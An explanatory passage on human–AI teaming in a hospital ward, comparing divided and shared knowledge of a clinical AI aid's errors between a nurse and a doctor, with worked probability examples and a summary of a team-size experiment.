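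One reason to divide the knowledge is that people see different things at work and have limited time to learn. The nurse will always know more about stray readings than the doctors. Specialists are also less likely to share a blind spot, and Sheffer's trios benefited from having members who knew things the others did not. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming* cites classic research in which teams with coordinated knowledge did better than those whose knowledge was redundant or poorly aligned.

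The 2010 and 2017 meta-analyses of all-human teams differ on whether transactive memory or shared mental models are more closely linked to performance.

Suppose half of the aid's errors come from stray readings and half involve surgical patients. If the nurse and the senior doctor divide knowledge of these errors between them, the nurse spots 90% of those from stray readings and the doctor spots 90% of the surgical ones, but neither spots any of the other kind. If they share the same knowledge, each independently spots 60% of both kinds.

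| Share of errors that somebody points out | Divided knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Both present, and both always speak up | 90% | 84% |
| Only one present | 45% | 60% |
| Both present, but the nurse speaks up half the time | 67.5% | 72% |

Dividing the knowledge between the nurse and the doctor works better only while both are present and willing to speak. Shared knowledge is safer in a strict hierarchy or on a ward with changing shifts. The advantage of sharing shrinks if the nurse and the doctor learned from the same examples, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

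The two approaches can be combined. Everyone on the ward could learn that the aid has trouble with stray readings and surgical patients, and whom to ask about each, while only the nurse and the senior doctor would need to know the details. A colleague alone at night would then know when to doubt the aid, even without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. None of the experiments described here compared these arrangements in teams that share an AI.

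### Team size

The Procter & Gamble experiment is the closest of these studies to a test of team size, if the AI counts as a member. Compared with proposals from one person without AI, average quality was 0.24 standard deviations higher for proposals from two people without AI, 0.37 higher for those from one person with AI, and 0.39 higher for those from two people with AI. Once a person had the AI, adding a colleague therefore made little difference to average quality. However, pairs with AI produced more proposals in the top 10% than people working alone without it. The experiment had no teams of more than two people, and it measured proposals, not what people understood about the AI.

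Larger teams have more people who might notice an error, but a lone doubter faces more opposition. Lee and colleagues chose groups of three seniors and one junior because earlier research found that pressure to conform grows until about three people hold the majority view, then levels off.

Suppose each member has a 20% chance of noticing an error in the aid's advice. Members who notice it speak up 80% of the time in a team of three, and 50% of the time in larger teams. The chance that somebody mentions the error is then 41% in a team of three (1 − 0.84³) and only 47% in a team of six (1 − 0.9⁶). If members of a team of twelve speak up as often as those in a team of six, the chance reaches 72%. But twelve people form 66 pairs who may understand the aid differently, compared with three pairs in a team of three, so they would have much more to discuss before they shared a model of it.
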